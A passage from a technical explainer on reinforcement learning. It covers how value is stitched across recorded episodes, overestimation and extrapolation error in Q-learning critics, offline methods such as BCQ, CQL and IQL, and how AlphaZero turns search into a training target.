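A λ-return averages the n-step returns of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. At λ = 0 it is the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it is the Monte Carlo return. The recorded episode from A has only two steps, so its λ-return is

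$$(1-\lambda)\times 9 + \lambda \times 0 = 9(1-\lambda)$$

Going right therefore beats going left only if λ is below 8/9, or below 7/9 if we use Expected Sarsa's 4.5 instead of 9. At λ = 0.95, the targets for going right are 0.45 and 0.225, so the critic prefers going left even though it bootstraps. So to judge a training setup, we need to know λ or n as well as whether the critic bootstraps.

### What Q-learning makes of a fixed record

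In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) prove what a table of action values converges to if Q-learning keeps sampling from a fixed batch of recorded steps and the agent collects no new ones.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* defines a second environment from the batch, with the same states and actions as the real one. An action that the batch contains in a given state leads to each next state as often as it did in the batch. If the batch does not contain the action in that state, taking it ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial value of its table entry. Theorem 1 states that Q-learning on the batch converges to the optimal values of this second environment. Repeatedly sampling steps from the batch amounts to acting in the second environment, so the ordinary convergence proof applies. Q-learning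 never updates the entry for an action missing from the batch, so the entry keeps its initial value, which equals the reward the second environment gives for that action.

If all entries start at 0, the five recorded steps give the second environment optimal values of 10 for y at C and 9 for going right at A or B. Q-learning thus finds the best route that can be assembled from the recorded steps, as a planner with a map of those steps would. For z, the second environment contains only the starting value of 0.

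Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that, if the same action in the same state always has the same result, the batch gives a policy's exact value for any reward function if and only if every step the policy takes appears in the batch at least once. The route of going right and then taking y meets this condition, so 9 is its true value, even though the agent has never followed it. When results depend on chance, a single recording can give the wrong value. If y gave a reward of 10 only half the time and the agent received it on its one trial, Q-learning would still value going right at 9, although the true value would be 4.5.

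Errors travel backward along the same path as correct values. If the entry for z starts at 50, the target for going right at A becomes 0.9 × 50 = 45. Fujimoto and colleagues remove this error by restricting the max operator to actions that the batch contains in that state:

$$R + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

With this target, the value of going right at A returns to 9, whatever the entry for z is. They prove that the restricted version converges to the best policy that uses only recorded steps, if the environment is deterministic and the batch consists of complete episodes. From any state in the batch, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The restricted version gives full credit to the untried route but none to the untried action, so a system can credit untried routes without estimating the value of untried actions.

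### Convergence, and what an optimistic start does

The guarantee that Q-learning reaches the optimal values requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved this guarantee in *Q-Learning* for values stored in a table. The proof that Fujimoto and colleagues sketch also requires bounded rewards, a discount below 1, and step sizes that shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite. A batch that lacks z doesn't meet the condition on trying every action.

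Until the agent tries z, its entry for z in the table stays at the starting value. Suppose the agent is acting in the environment and always takes the action with the highest entry, and the entry for z starts at 50. Then, whatever reward z gives, the agent takes z on its first visit to C because 50 exceeds 10, and the high value spreads to the steps that lead to C, so the agent comes to prefer going right at A.

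The reward for z affects only what happens afterwards. With a step size of 0.1, each trial moves z's entry a tenth of the way toward the observed reward. If the reward is 0, the entry falls below 10 on the sixteenth trial and the agent switches to y. If the reward is −20, this happens on the ninth trial. If the reward is 20, the entry falls toward 20 and the agent keeps taking z, which is the best action.

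Engineers use optimistic starting values to make an agent explore. An agent whose entries all start at 50 will eventually try every action in the states it keeps visiting. If one of those actions leads to state D, with its reward of 100, the agent will find it, but it would enter a state with a reward of −100 just as readily.

When the agent can act, it corrects optimistic value estimates by trying the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that nothing corrects these estimates in a fixed batch. If z's value starts at 50, training on the five recorded steps produces a policy that goes right at A and then takes z, with a predicted return of 45, however long training lasts. In a neural network, no one sets z's value by hand. The value the network produces, including what Fujimoto and colleagues call extrapolation error, is a separate matter.

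### When episodes do not cross

The value of y could reach A because both episodes passed through exactly the same state, C. That rarely happens in a large environment. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path hardly ever does. Where paths don't cross, value can pass from one episode to another only if the critic treats similar states alike. Stitching then depends on how the network generalises as well as on the target.

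In their experiments, agents receive a goal along with the state and have to reach it. They call it exact stitching when the training data contain one trajectory from the start to a waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal, but none from the start to the goal. The three-state example is exact stitching with C as the waypoint. In generalised stitching, the data contain no such shared waypoint, and the first trajectory ends somewhere other than where the second begins.

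To separate these cases, Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent picks up boxes and places them on target squares. The grid has no walls or dead ends, and its states are discrete, so the experimenters can tell whether the agent has been in a given state before. Even small grids have many states. Three boxes can be arranged in 560 ways on a 4×4 grid, and eight boxes can be arranged in over a million ways on a 5×5 grid.

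The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a 6×6 grid. In training, all boxes start in one quarter of the grid and the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by combining two familiar moves between adjacent quarters. The Few-to-Many task tests generalised stitching on a 5×5 grid. In training, some boxes are already on their targets and the agent has to move only the rest, but in the test it has to move all of them.

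The experiments compare critics trained on TD targets with critics trained on Monte Carlo targets. They test both versions of deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network form of Q-learning, and of C-learning, which learns by classification how likely the agent is to reach a goal. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns to tell goals that followed a given action from goals that didn't, uses only Monte Carlo data. The agents have no separate actor and draw their actions from a softmax over the critic's values. Each trains on 500 million steps. The experiments measure success rate, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the rates in training and in the test. The TD target, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues write it, uses the value of the next action, as in Sarsa, with no max operator, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of bootstrapping.

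On Quarters with a single box, the TD version of DQN succeeds almost every time in both training and the test, while CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning show a large gap between the two. We would expect this from the example. But DQN's test performance falls with each added box and reaches 0% with four, although the other methods fail sooner. The agent should carry all the boxes to the adjacent quarter before moving any of them on. Bootstrapping joins the two halves of this route, but the agent leaves it when it takes one box toward the goal early. That creates an arrangement that never occurred in training, so the critic's values there have no data behind them.

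Few-to-Many avoids this difficulty because the agent can solve the test without leaving the kinds of state it met in training. Only the pairing of state and goal is new. The Monte Carlo critics do much better here. CRL, trained to move three of four boxes, still performs well when it has to move all four. With three boxes, one of them already in place during training, every method except Monte Carlo DQN has a fairly small gap, and TD DQN has almost none. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute Monte Carlo DQN's poor result to weak exploration. The gap widens for all methods when the agent has fewer boxes to move in training, and TD DQN holds up best.

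The two tasks differ both in whether the data contain a shared waypoint and in whether the agent is likely to stray into unfamiliar states, and the second difference seems to matter more. This explains the results, which may look odd together because exact stitching should be easier than generalised stitching.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. The gap narrowed for both TD and Monte Carlo critics, with the largest gains for CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning. Building a rule about distances into the network's architecture made performance worse. The researchers conclude that critic size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo targets. *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, a near-identical abstract for the machine-learning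 conference ICML, makes the more cautious claim that the difference between the two kinds of target narrows as networks grow.

The evidence better supports the cautious wording. Critic size was tested only on Few-to-Many, where Monte Carlo critics were already doing well, so we don't know whether a larger Monte Carlo critic would close the gap on Quarters, where bootstrapping had a clear advantage. The study also used a small grid with six actions and did not include actors trained separately from the critic.

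The three-state example shows a further limit on how much generalisation can help a Monte Carlo critic. The box tasks test pairs of state and goal for which the data contain no return, so the network can estimate a value from similar cases. At A, the data do contain a return for going right, and it is 0. A larger network could fit that 0 more closely, and would then be less likely to value going right at 9. A TD or Q-learning target, by contrast, can replace a low observed return with a higher one.

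### Training a policy on outcomes without a critic

Some methods have no critic and instead train a policy by supervised learning on recorded experience. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the outcome that followed, which may be a goal the agent reached or the return it collected. The operator then gives the policy a desired outcome, and the policy outputs the action it predicts for that outcome.

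*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) examines the version that uses returns. The example shows how that version can fail. The best return available from A is 9, but the record pairs A only with returns of 0, for going right, and 1, for going left. A policy given a target return of 9 at A has no matching case in the record, and if it uses the nearest return recorded there, it goes left. The record does pair a return of 9 with going right at B, and a network might carry this over to A if the two states look alike, but nothing in the training objective makes it use the fact that going right leads to C from both states.

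In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) generalise the point to methods that use goals. They show that stitching corresponds to what they call combinatorial generalisation, which means handling a state and a goal that the system has met separately but never together. They argue that ordinary supervised learning gives no reason to expect this, even with unlimited data and very large models. The supervised methods failed to stitch on datasets built to test for it.

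This argument is compatible with the finding that larger Monte Carlo critics stitch better, because it concerns what the training objective guarantees, and a network can generalise in useful ways that its objective doesn't guarantee. The two studies also tested different systems. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained critics, which compare all the available actions for a goal, on data that the agents kept collecting themselves, whereas Ghugare and colleagues tested policies that reproduce recorded actions. Supervised training therefore doesn't guarantee stitching, but stitching may still arise from generalisation.

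Stitching can also be restored. Ghugare and colleagues propose enlarging the data. In the example, an extra training case could label going right at A with the outcome that the other episode reached from C. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead gives the policy an estimate of how likely it is to reach the goal and maximises that estimate. This brings back a kind of action value, so a system described as supervised may contain one.

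### How far value travels before errors take over

In the example, value had to travel back one step. A longer route needs many such updates, and each trains one estimate toward another that may itself be wrong. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works with neural networks.

Park and colleagues' simplest test is a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. The agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. They trained a DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets on datasets that covered the lock evenly. The one-step version's performance dropped faster as the lock grew longer.

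They also measured the TD error, which is the distance between an estimate and its target, and the distance between the estimate and the true value. The TD error was similar for both versions, but the distance from the true value was much larger for the one-step version and grew with the distance from the end. A critic's estimates can therefore be close to their targets and still far from the true values, because the targets are wrong too. If each update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the one-step critic would be wrong by about 41 at the start of the longest lock, while the 64-step critic, which needs only 64 updates to span it, would be wrong by 0.64. At the start, the right action is better than the wrong one by only the penalty for a single step, so a small difference between the errors for the two actions is enough to reverse the choice. Larger networks and slower learning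 brought little or no improvement.

Park and colleagues then turned to simulated robots that had to rearrange cubes, solve button puzzles or walk through a maze. The data were up to a billion steps of undirected activity, such as moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the hardest task, which had eight cubes. Using a network with 591 million parameters did not solve the problem. Switching from one-step to n-step targets, with nothing else changed, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Only their own method, which also splits the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them, did more than trivially well on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

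This is consistent with the box world results, where larger critics helped, because those episodes lasted only 100 steps. Together, the two studies suggest that a larger network can help a critic connect unfamiliar combinations of states and goals, but does much less to reduce errors that build up over thousands of updates.

Longer returns have a drawback, as the two-step target at A showed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal within each short segment. If the segment contains a bad choice, as the segment from A does, the target includes the result of that choice. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can destroy information that no algorithm could recover, but accepts that shortening it often helps in practice. Raising n to stop errors from building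 up also reduces the number of places where the critic can join one episode to another.

Other methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. *Transitive RL* (Park et al., 2026) uses a divide-and-conquer scheme. In principle, the number of successive updates it needs grows with the logarithm of a route's length, while one-step TD learning needs a number proportional to the length. For a route of 4,096 steps, repeated halving takes 12 rounds. Park et al. report that the method performed best among comparable methods on very long tasks.

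Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, join episodes through a graph search instead of the critic's updates. Their system groups similar states from different episodes into the nodes of a graph, links nodes that are only a few steps apart, and runs a shortest-path search to choose subgoals. The search finds the untried route, so a learned policy only has to get from one node to the next. On the task that depends most on stitching episodes together, the system scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method.

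## What a critic says about an action nobody has tried

All the stitching methods above value a new route by joining actions whose results are recorded. No result is recorded for z at C, so z's entry in a table keeps its starting value. A neural network still outputs an estimate for z, and any update rule that uses the critic's estimates for all actions will use that one too.

### Two environments with the same record

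Two versions of the three-state environment could differ only in the reward for z, which is 20 in one and −20 in the other. The five recorded steps don't include z, so they are the same in both. A learning algorithm computes its updates from the recorded steps, its starting parameters and perhaps some random numbers. If these are the same in both environments, so are the updates, the critic and the policy. Until the agent takes z, a policy that favours z when the reward is 20 therefore also favours it when the reward is −20.

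The argument applies to every learner, with or without a critic. If training favours z, that preference cannot depend on z's reward. It must come from the learner's assumptions, which include its starting values, its network structure, how it represents actions, and anything earlier training left in its weights. The rewards for x and y still matter, because the assumptions determine how those rewards carry over to z.

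The argument also requires that the agent observe no clue to the difference between the two environments. If a light had been on whenever an action gave a high reward, and was on beside z in only one of the environments, a learner could rightly treat them differently. Tests of training setups can use such cues.

### How a network arrives at a number

The simplest critic that generalises is a straight line. If we code x, y and z as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the critic's estimate at C is

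$$\hat{Q}(C,a) = w_0 + w_1 a$$

The record gives 0 for x and 10 for y, so the fitted line is 10a, which gives 20 for z. A greedy policy now takes z at C. The Q-learning target for going right at A becomes 0.9 × 20 = 18, twice the value of the best recorded route.

The record gives no reason to prefer this coding. If we code z as −1, the same line gives it −10, and the target at A returns to 9. A third critic could give each action its own weight and add a constant shared by all actions. Gradient descent from zero then finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and the constant is 3.33, which is also the estimate for z.

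| How the critic describes z | Estimate for z | Target for going right at A |
|---|---|---|
| As 2, with x as 0 and y as 1 | 20 | 18 |
| As −1, with x as 0 and y as 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Own weight plus a shared constant | 3.33 | 9 |
| Own table entry, starting at 0 | 0 | 9 |

All four critics fit the recorded rewards exactly, so we can't use a low training error to judge whether the estimate for z is right. A deep network learns its own features during training instead of using a coding chosen by hand, and it is hard to predict which row of the table it will resemble.

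A critic that generalises can misjudge untried actions even when its data contains only optimal behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues construct an environment with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ at s₀ gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The data contains only the best behaviour, which is to take a₁ at s₀ and then a₀ at s₁ to return. Their critic values an action by averaging the recorded results of the same action in nearby states. Since each action is recorded in only one state, the critic gives it the same value in both. With a discount of 0.9, that value is 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for a₀. Both values are correct in the state where the action was recorded, but the greedy policy wrongly takes a₁ at s₁ too.

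### Why the max operator selects errors

Errors that average zero also become a bias when an algorithm takes the highest of several estimates. Suppose a state has ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 1.54. The next update passes on 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 to the step that leads into the state, although there is no reward. With two actions, the expected maximum would be 0.56.

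Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, used this effect to explain why Q-learning often failed with neural networks. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they calculated that an update overestimates its target by an average of

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, as when several movements take a robot to similar places. It disappears when the best action is so much better than the others that no error can change the order. Thrun and Schwartz expect it to be smaller in games, which often have few good moves.

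Small biases matter because the values of neighbouring states on a long route differ very little. For a 60-step route with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 at the end, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail if ε exceeds 0.00943. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The best of their function approximators failed completely once the discount reached 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible return was 1.

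Errors from any source can make the highest value estimate too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if all m actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is 1/3. They also fitted curves to the exact values of ten actions, without noise, at a sample of states. The highest estimate was still above the true value almost everywhere, because each curve had errors at states outside its sample. A more flexible curve fitted the sampled states better but had larger errors elsewhere.

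The max operator also tends to pick the actions the critic has the least data on. Suppose nine of the ten actions now have plenty of data, so their errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the untried action's error still has a standard deviation of 1. The untried action then has the highest estimate about 44 percent of the time, instead of 10 percent. When it does, its estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average.

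### Using a second critic

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes keeping two critics that learn from separate experience. One critic selects the next action it rates highest, and the other estimates that action's value. In the example with ten equal actions, the second critic's estimate for the selected action averages 0, because its errors did not affect the selection. If the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the best action's value, because the first critic sometimes selects a worse one.

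Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Each update used the highest of many noisy estimates for the same state, so the overestimates accumulated throughout the run. A step size that shrank more slowly brought the values down to about $9.60. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

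Double DQN, the deep-network version of double Q-learning, selects an action with the current network and estimates that action's value with a delayed copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that ordinary DQN overestimated its returns on Atari games, sometimes enormously. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games. But the delayed copy is not an independent critic, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only a partial remedy for the bias.

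Adding a second critic also barely changes the estimate for z in the straight-line example. If both critics code the actions as 0, 1 and 2, both fit the same line and value z at 20. Double Q-learning removes errors that differ by chance between two critics, but not an error that follows from an assumption they share.

Agreement among critics is weak evidence that the data cover an action. Fujimoto and colleagues trained groups of four and ten critics on an expert's data and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. If disagreement were a good measure of missing data, the policy would have copied the expert. The value estimates stayed stable, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions with either group.

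### Credit for routes the policy cannot follow

The max operator can also cause errors in a critic's value estimates without noise. Q-learning picks the best action separately at each next state, as if the agent could make all these choices. This works for a table, where every entry can change independently, but a network with shared weights may be unable to represent some combinations of choices. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias.

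Their example has four states in a row. The agent starts in the first state, and action a₂ always moves it one state forward. Action a₁ ends the episode, except that in the first state it has a 10 percent chance of sending the agent straight to the fourth. The only rewards are 0.3 for a₁ in the first state and 2 for a₂ in the fourth. Without discounting, the best plan is to take a₂ everywhere and collect 2.

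The critic has two weights. Its features are chosen so that it gives a₂ the highest value in the second state only if the first weight is positive, and in the third state only if that weight is negative. No greedy policy based on this critic can therefore get through the whole row. The best such policy takes a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the fourth, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

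Q-learning doesn't find this policy. When the critic assigns a high value to the third state, the update raises the value of moving there from the second state. But the same update moves the weight in a direction that makes a₂ unattractive in the third state, which removes the reason for the high value. As a result, training settles on a policy worth only 0.3.

The value of 9 that stitching gives to going right at A assumes that one policy can both go right at A and take y at C. If shared weights prevent that combination, the critic credits an untried route that its own policy can't follow. Lu and colleagues point out that more data won't help, and that any critic of fixed size has some set of choices it can't combine. Their remedy stores several possible values for each action, along with the choices each value depends on, and discards a value when its choices conflict. Lu and both co-authors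 returned to the problem as part of a larger team (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020).

### Learning from data that another agent collected

A critic's errors about untried actions do the most harm when the agent can't try those actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the unrealistic value that a critic assigns to a state and action missing from its data. They say this error can arise because the data contain nothing similar to the action, contain too few examples to show how often each result occurs, or contain the action so rarely that training gives it little weight.

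They measured the effect with DDPG, whose actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent had to learn from each of three sets of data without acting itself:

- For the final-buffer batch, another DDPG agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the new agent then learned from everything it had recorded.
- For the concurrent batch, two agents trained side by side on the same growing record, but only one of them acted.
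- For the imitation batch, a fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour.

In all three cases, the agent that only watched performed much worse than the one that had acted. The concurrent result is especially informative because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. The acting agent's value estimates were stable, while the watching agent's were unstable or grew without limit. An agent trained on expert data also failed to learn the task. Its critic assigned high values to actions the expert never took, so the agent soon began taking them.

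A small change to the running example shows how estimates can grow without limit. Let y pay 10 and return the agent to C instead of ending the episode, and keep the coding of 0, 1 and 2. The true value of always taking y is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Since the line always puts z at twice the value of y, the target for y is

$$10 + 0.9 \times 2\,\hat{Q}(C,y) = 10 + 1.8\,\hat{Q}(C,y)$$

If we refit the line after each update, the estimate for y goes from 10 to 28, 60.4 and 118.7, and keeps growing. This happens even though the agent has tried y and every recorded reward is correct, because the error in the untried action's estimate feeds back into the estimate for y.

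### Tandem experiments

The feedback through the target suggests that bootstrapping is the cause. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this on Atari games by pairing two Double DQN agents. Only one agent chose the actions, but both trained on the same data in the same order, starting from different random weights.

The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million training steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average across 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less similar for other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive critic strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

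To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the targets that the active agent's networks computed. This stopped the passive agent from overestimating values relative to the active one, but it closed only a small part of the performance gap. They conclude that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

A stricter version of the experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The experimenters trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing while the copy learned from its games. The copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same happened when they replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, and even when they fitted the network to Monte Carlo returns. These critics became accurate for the actions the frozen agent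 usually took but sometimes overestimated the rare ones, and a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate will act on such errors.

A Monte Carlo critic can still overvalue an untried action, even though the previous section showed that it isn't guaranteed to credit untried routes. Its target has no bootstrapping or max operator, so errors don't spread backward, but a policy that compares the critic's estimates at C can still choose z.

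The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent acted at random more often, because the data then covered more of the alternatives. A larger store of past steps mostly delayed the decline, and extra updates on the same data made the decline worse. Data from the passive agent's own play helped most. The gap shrank substantially when this made up 10 to 20 percent of the data and disappeared when it made up half.

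### Acting on a wrong estimate

As with the optimistic table entries in the previous section, an agent that collects its own data corrects a network's overestimates by acting on them. But when actions share weights, correcting one estimate can make others less accurate. If z turns out to give a reward of 0, a straight line can't fit the rewards 0, 10 and 0. The best fit predicts 3.33 for all three actions, so the estimate for y, which was correct, becomes wrong.

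Fujimoto and colleagues note that such overestimates can also encourage exploration, as optimistic starting values do. But van Hasselt and colleagues warn against treating overestimation as deliberate optimism. Exploration bonuses raise the values of actions whose estimates are uncertain. The max operator's overestimates come from the updates themselves and can affect actions whose estimates seem certain, so they can slow learning.

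An agent that keeps acting tends to correct its overestimates, but its underestimates can persist. If the critic values z at −10 when its actual reward is 20, a greedy agent never takes z, and only random exploration can reveal the error. When training uses a fixed batch of data, both kinds of error persist, but the overestimates determine what the policy does.

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, found extrapolation error even in an agent that collected its own data, after they had enlarged the part of the critic's input that describes the action. On a simulated four-legged robot, performance dipped when the value estimates jumped. They expected interaction to correct the errors eventually, so they only needed to limit the damage until then. They tracked the range of the critic's values for recorded actions and clipped the target to this range. In the straight-line example,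 clipping would cut 20 to 10 and bring the target for going right at A back to 9. A greedy policy would still take z at C, because clipping changes the value that the update passes back, not the order of the actions at C.

Even when observed rewards quickly correct the critic, trying an action once can matter a great deal if the action does serious harm or training stops soon afterwards.

### Excluding, lowering or never asking

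Researchers who train agents on fixed data have developed several methods to keep errors about untried actions from affecting the policy. The main ones differ in how they treat an action like z.

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed alongside the Hopper experiments, excludes it. The tabular version, described in the previous section, takes the maximum only over recorded actions. With continuous actions, the agent almost never repeats an action exactly, so BCQ trains a second network to generate actions similar to those recorded in a given state. It draws ten candidates, adjusts each slightly to raise the critic's estimate, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. To compute its targets, it uses two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate. At C, the generator would propose x and y, so the critic's estimate for z would never enter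 a target.

BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the agent that collected the data on every task, including one with noisy demonstrations. When Fujimoto and colleagues allowed larger adjustments to the candidate actions on the expert data, performance fell and the values became less stable. BCQ also depends on its generator, and they suspect that it was occasionally unstable on another robot task because the generator proposed actions unlike the recorded ones.

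Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues published in 2020, lets the critic value z but pushes the estimate down. In its common form, it adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss for each recorded state and action:

$$c\,\Big[\log \sum_a e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)} - \hat{Q}(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\Big]$$

where c sets the strength. The first term pushes every estimate down, with most of the force on the highest, and the second pushes the recorded action back up. If the estimates at C are 0, 10 and 20, z receives over 99.9 percent of the downward push. It has no recorded step to push it back up, so it keeps falling until it is well below y, where the push almost disappears. A critic with separate entries can lower z on its own. The straight-line critic has to flatten its line to do so, which also distorts its estimate for y.

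CQL lowers its value estimate for z in the same way whether z really pays 20 or −20, as the argument about the two environments requires. It replaces whatever estimate the network would otherwise have produced with a more pessimistic one. This protects the agent from pursuing rewards that don't exist, but also makes it pass over real rewards that its data do not cover.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the critic about z during training. It learns a state value from the recorded actions alone, with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. A setting τ between 0.5 and 1 determines how lopsided the loss is. At C, where the recorded actions are worth 0 and 10, the state value v satisfies

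$$\tau(10 - v) = (1-\tau)\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 10\tau$$

With τ at 0.5 this gives 5, the average, and with τ at 0.9 it gives 9. Going right at A is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is close to the 9 that Q-learning finds and far above the 1 for going left. IQL therefore gives the untried route a high value without estimating the value of the untried action. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than the state value. The policy's probability for z can still change if z shares features with a recorded action, as it can under a plain policy gradient.

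All of these methods make the policy favour y over z, and all can still make it favour going right at A. A developer using one of them should expect training to combine recorded steps in new ways, but should be more surprised if the policy favours an action that has no data.

The boundary between recorded and unrecorded actions is less clear when actions are continuous. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to define it better by assuming that the recorded actions in a state lie close to a smooth surface within the space of all possible actions. If a robot has always moved two joints together, moving both a little further stays close to that surface, while moving only one leaves it. Kim and Lee argue that extrapolation error grows faster away from the surface than along it. Their method trains its generator to produce actions along the surface and uses artificial actions at right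 angles to it as examples of what to avoid. It was competitive with existing methods on standard simulated robots, although the geometric argument rests on assumptions about the network that hold only approximately.

They also point to a weakness in earlier methods that keep the policy close to the data. The guaranteed limit on the error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. On long tasks, the guarantee therefore allows a large error even when the policy departs only slightly from the data.

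### When the estimate is right

A critic's estimate for an untried action is right by more than luck when its assumptions fit the environment. If rewards at C rise by 10 with each step in the coding, the straight line gives the exact value of z after one trial each of x and y. More generally, a linear critic is right about an untried action if the true values are linear in the critic's features and the action's features are a weighted sum of those of recorded actions. Here z's features equal twice y's minus x's, so the estimate for z is 2 × 10 − 0 = 20.

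Noise makes the critic's estimates less reliable the further an action is from the data. If the recorded rewards for x and y each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the estimate for z has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. For an action coded as 10, it is about 13.5. On longer tasks, these errors enter the targets for earlier steps. Ostrovski and colleagues cite a result by Wang and others that learning from a fixed batch can be inefficient even when the data cover the states well and a linear critic can represent the true values.

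A critic can value untried actions accurately enough to train a policy when those actions are close to recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of random behaviour on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Ordinary DDPG learned both tasks from these data alone, although it had failed on Hopper with a million steps. Because the actions were continuous, the learned policy must have used many that were not exactly in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the success to the small size of the tasks, which allowed random behaviour to cover them. The critic was estimating values between nearby examples, which is much easier than valuing an action unlike any in the data.

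Ostrovski and colleagues provide evidence that good features can make up for missing data. In one version of the tandem experiment, the passive agent shared the lower layers of the active agent's five-layer network and trained only the rest. The more layers the two agents shared, the better the passive agent performed, and when it trained only the final layer, it did as well as the active one. The passive agent's data were still incomplete, but the shared features came from an agent that had been able to act on its mistakes and learn from the results.

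## How this differs from search through a model

A program with a model of the environment can also come to favour a route it has never taken, by simulating it. The model takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. At A in the three-state example, the program could simulate going right to C, try x and y in simulation, and find that going right and then taking y is worth 9. Q-learning with a table stores the same number, as the theorem by Fujimoto and colleagues implies. But a search compares the continuations again each time it runs, while a stored value reflects comparisons made in earlier updates. The search result and the stored value can therefore differ when the environment changes, or when the agent faces a choice that its record doesn't cover.

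### How AlphaZero turns a search into a training target

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability π(a) for each move and a value V for the position. Search and training then work as follows:

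1. Starting from the current position, the program uses the rules of the game to simulate a line of play. It prefers moves with a high estimated value, a high probability under the network and few visits so far.
2. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program averages this estimate into the values of the moves that led there.
3. After 800 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position. These shares, written σ(a) here, form the search's recommendation, and the program draws its actual move from them.
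4. When the game ends with outcome G, which is 1, 0 or −1, the program adjusts the network to reduce

$$(G - V)^2 - \sum_a \sigma(a)\log\pi(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

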